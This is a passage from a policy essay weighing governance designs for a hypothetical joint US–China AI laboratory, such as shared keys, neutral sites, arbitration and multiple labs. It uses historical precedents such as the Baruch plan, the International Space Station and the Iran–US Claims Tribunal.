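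The comparison with bomb material is weaker for the weights, because a country that seizes one data centre may find a complete copy of the best model there. There would also be less warning, since building bombs from seized material takes time, while a government could use a seized model the same day. Spreading the chips therefore helps most if the weights stay divided or encrypted. But it also gives spies more sites to attack and, as in Schleswig-Holstein, hides each half from the other owner.

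### Baruch and the veto

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan relied more on openness and cooperative security than on immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules, and permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto them.

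Removing the veto over penalties fixed a real weakness, since a great power that broke the rules could otherwise have vetoed its own punishment. But most UN members sided with the United States, so a Soviet government without a veto would have had to accept whatever penalties its rivals chose. The Soviet government found the order of events just as unwelcome. The forum essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* notes that the United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were in place, and that the plan would have denied the Soviet Union the chance to build any.

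The Soviet Union answered five days later with a proposal to ban the weapons first and keep the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because no system of control could work without Soviet consent.

Removing a veto is harder still in a body with two members, because only the accuser would be left to vote. The owners would therefore need an outsider as judge. The original 1946 plan avoided this problem by making sure that the victims of a violation could respond without anyone's permission.

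### Halves that need each other

The International Space Station relies instead on Russian and American parts that cannot easily do without each other. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries signed the agreement governing the station in 1998. American solar panels supply most of the electricity, including some for the Russian side, and American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way. Russian engines relieve the gyroscopes when they reach their limit and push the station back up as the thin air slows it down.

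After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the West imposed sanctions. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, asked publicly who would stop the International Space Station from falling on America or Europe if cooperation ended. That July his successor, Yuri Borisov, said that Russia would leave the station after 2024. The same month, NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crew members, and by October an American had flown to the station on a Russian spacecraft and a Russian on an American one. In 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

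The space station partnership survived because leaving it would have endangered people from both countries and wrecked a station neither could replace quickly. The daily decisions were also technical, as they were at the Berlin Air Safety Centre. The United States still looked for substitutes for what Russia provided, as a partner that depends on a rival has good reason to do. NASA bought seats on Russian spacecraft for almost nine years before an American company began flying its astronauts in 2020. An American cargo ship tested raising the station's orbit in June 2022, and NASA later hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down at the end of its life.

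Mutual need can hold a partnership together, but it did not bring the United States and China into one in space. China was never a member of the International Space Station partnership. Since 2011 an American law has kept NASA from working directly with China without special approval, and in 2021 China began to assemble its own station.

Planners could try to build the same dependence into a laboratory. One owner might supply the chips and the other the electricity, or each might run half of a divided model. Neither could then take over the project or leave without a heavy loss. But each could also halt the project, and might threaten to do so during a trade dispute. The dependence would also end sooner than it has on the space station, because model weights, unlike a station, can be copied. An owner that obtained the complete weights would need its partner only for the next model.

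### Tie-breakers and deadlines

The United States and China could let a third party settle their disagreements over the laboratory, but both have rejected international rulings against them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and Washington vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague ruled against Chinese claims in the South China Sea, and Beijing declared the ruling void.

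The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal has done better. The two governments created it in 1981, as part of the settlement that freed American hostages in Tehran. It has three Iranian members, three Americans and three from other countries. In 1984 two of the Iranians physically attacked a Swedish colleague, yet the tribunal carried on and awarded American claimants more than $2 billion. Claimants could collect because their awards were paid directly from an account in the Netherlands where Iran had agreed to leave $1 billion.

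An arbitrator for a joint laboratory would similarly need to hold something, such as a piece of the key. Money in an account can settle a debt, but it could hardly compensate a government for a model that its rival had used without permission. The owners would also have to keep agreeing on an arbitrator. In the New Hebrides, the neutral president's post lapsed in 1939 and nobody filled it again.

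An arbitrator can also encourage the owners to settle. Under final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for some players' salaries, each side makes one proposal and the arbitrator must choose between them. In the earlier example, the cautious partner's ideal limit on training is 2 and the bold partner's is 8. If the arbitrator favours 5 and the partners propose 2 and 7, the arbitrator will choose 7 because it is closer. The cautious partner would have done better to propose 4. Both sides therefore have a reason to move towards the middle, although a gap may remain if they are unsure what the arbitrator favours.

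Deadlines can also help prevent deadlock. Intelsat's early rules required the American votes plus 12.5 per cent for important decisions. On budgets, contracts, satellites and launches, the 12.5 per cent fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them on their own. But the rule gave the United States a reason to wait rather than compromise with Europe.

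A falling voting threshold cannot help a council of two, because lowering it would let one owner decide alone. The owners could instead agree in advance on what happens by default if they deadlock on each kind of decision. For example, last year's budget might continue, and the inspectors might keep their powers until both owners voted to end them. This would prevent a quarrel from closing the laboratory by accident. But it would not settle whether to start a training run, since the owner that liked the default could refuse to discuss the matter.

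### Neutral ground

If the laboratory were outside the United States and China, neither owner would have the advantages of a host, such as control over visas, electricity and the police. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest somewhere like Singapore, because it has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both countries.

Singapore is also small. Its electricity system supplies about eight gigawatts at peak, and a single large AI data centre can now use one gigawatt or more. Singapore could not defend the site against either owner, and would depend on both for trade. Its government would gain power over the laboratory, and might benefit from favouring one side. A neutral site would also leave the owners unequal in other ways. For example, the United States could still refuse to replace American chips as they wore out.

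Bostrom also warns that if an international laboratory's staff came from many countries and some had diplomatic protection, it would be hard to stop them from stealing models before anyone had made them safe. Hausenloy and colleagues propose keeping the machines off the internet, dividing the work so that few people see all of it, and making leaks punishable by prison. But a spy who got home to the government that had sent them would have little to fear.

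### Several laboratories instead of one

Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. They think a variety of approaches would probably speed up safety research, but admit that a network would be harder to secure and control. A dispute at one laboratory would not stop the others, and an owner that dominated one would not control them all.

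The added risk of theft depends on what the laboratories share. Suppose each has an independent 5 per cent chance a year of having its weights stolen. If eight laboratories all hold the same weights, the yearly chance that a thief gets them from at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. If each kept its own models, a thief would get only what one laboratory had, but the partners would no longer be working on the same thing.

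Two countries that shared several laboratories might also divide them by nationality, with Americans running some and Chinese scientists running others. Each government would then have a national programme inside the joint one, and could break away by doing little more than barring the other from the laboratories it ran.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it makes less likely | What it makes more likely |
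|---|---|---|
| Key that needs both owners | Capture | Deadlock |
| Key that needs two of three, with a neutral holder | Deadlock | Capture by an owner that wins over the neutral |
| Key that also needs an outsider | Collusion | Deadlock |
| American majority, as in Forethought's plan | Deadlock | American control and a separate Chinese project |
| Shares open to the world | Deadlock and collusion | Control by the host government |
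| Plants spread among countries | Capture by seizure | Theft |
| No veto over punishment | Deadlock over violations | Control by whichever side has the majority |
| Halves that need each other | Capture and breakout | Deadlock |
| Defaults agreed in advance | Closure by accident | Stalling by the side the default favours |
| Neutral site | Capture by a host owner | Theft and dependence on the host |
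| Several laboratories | Deadlock | Breakout and theft |
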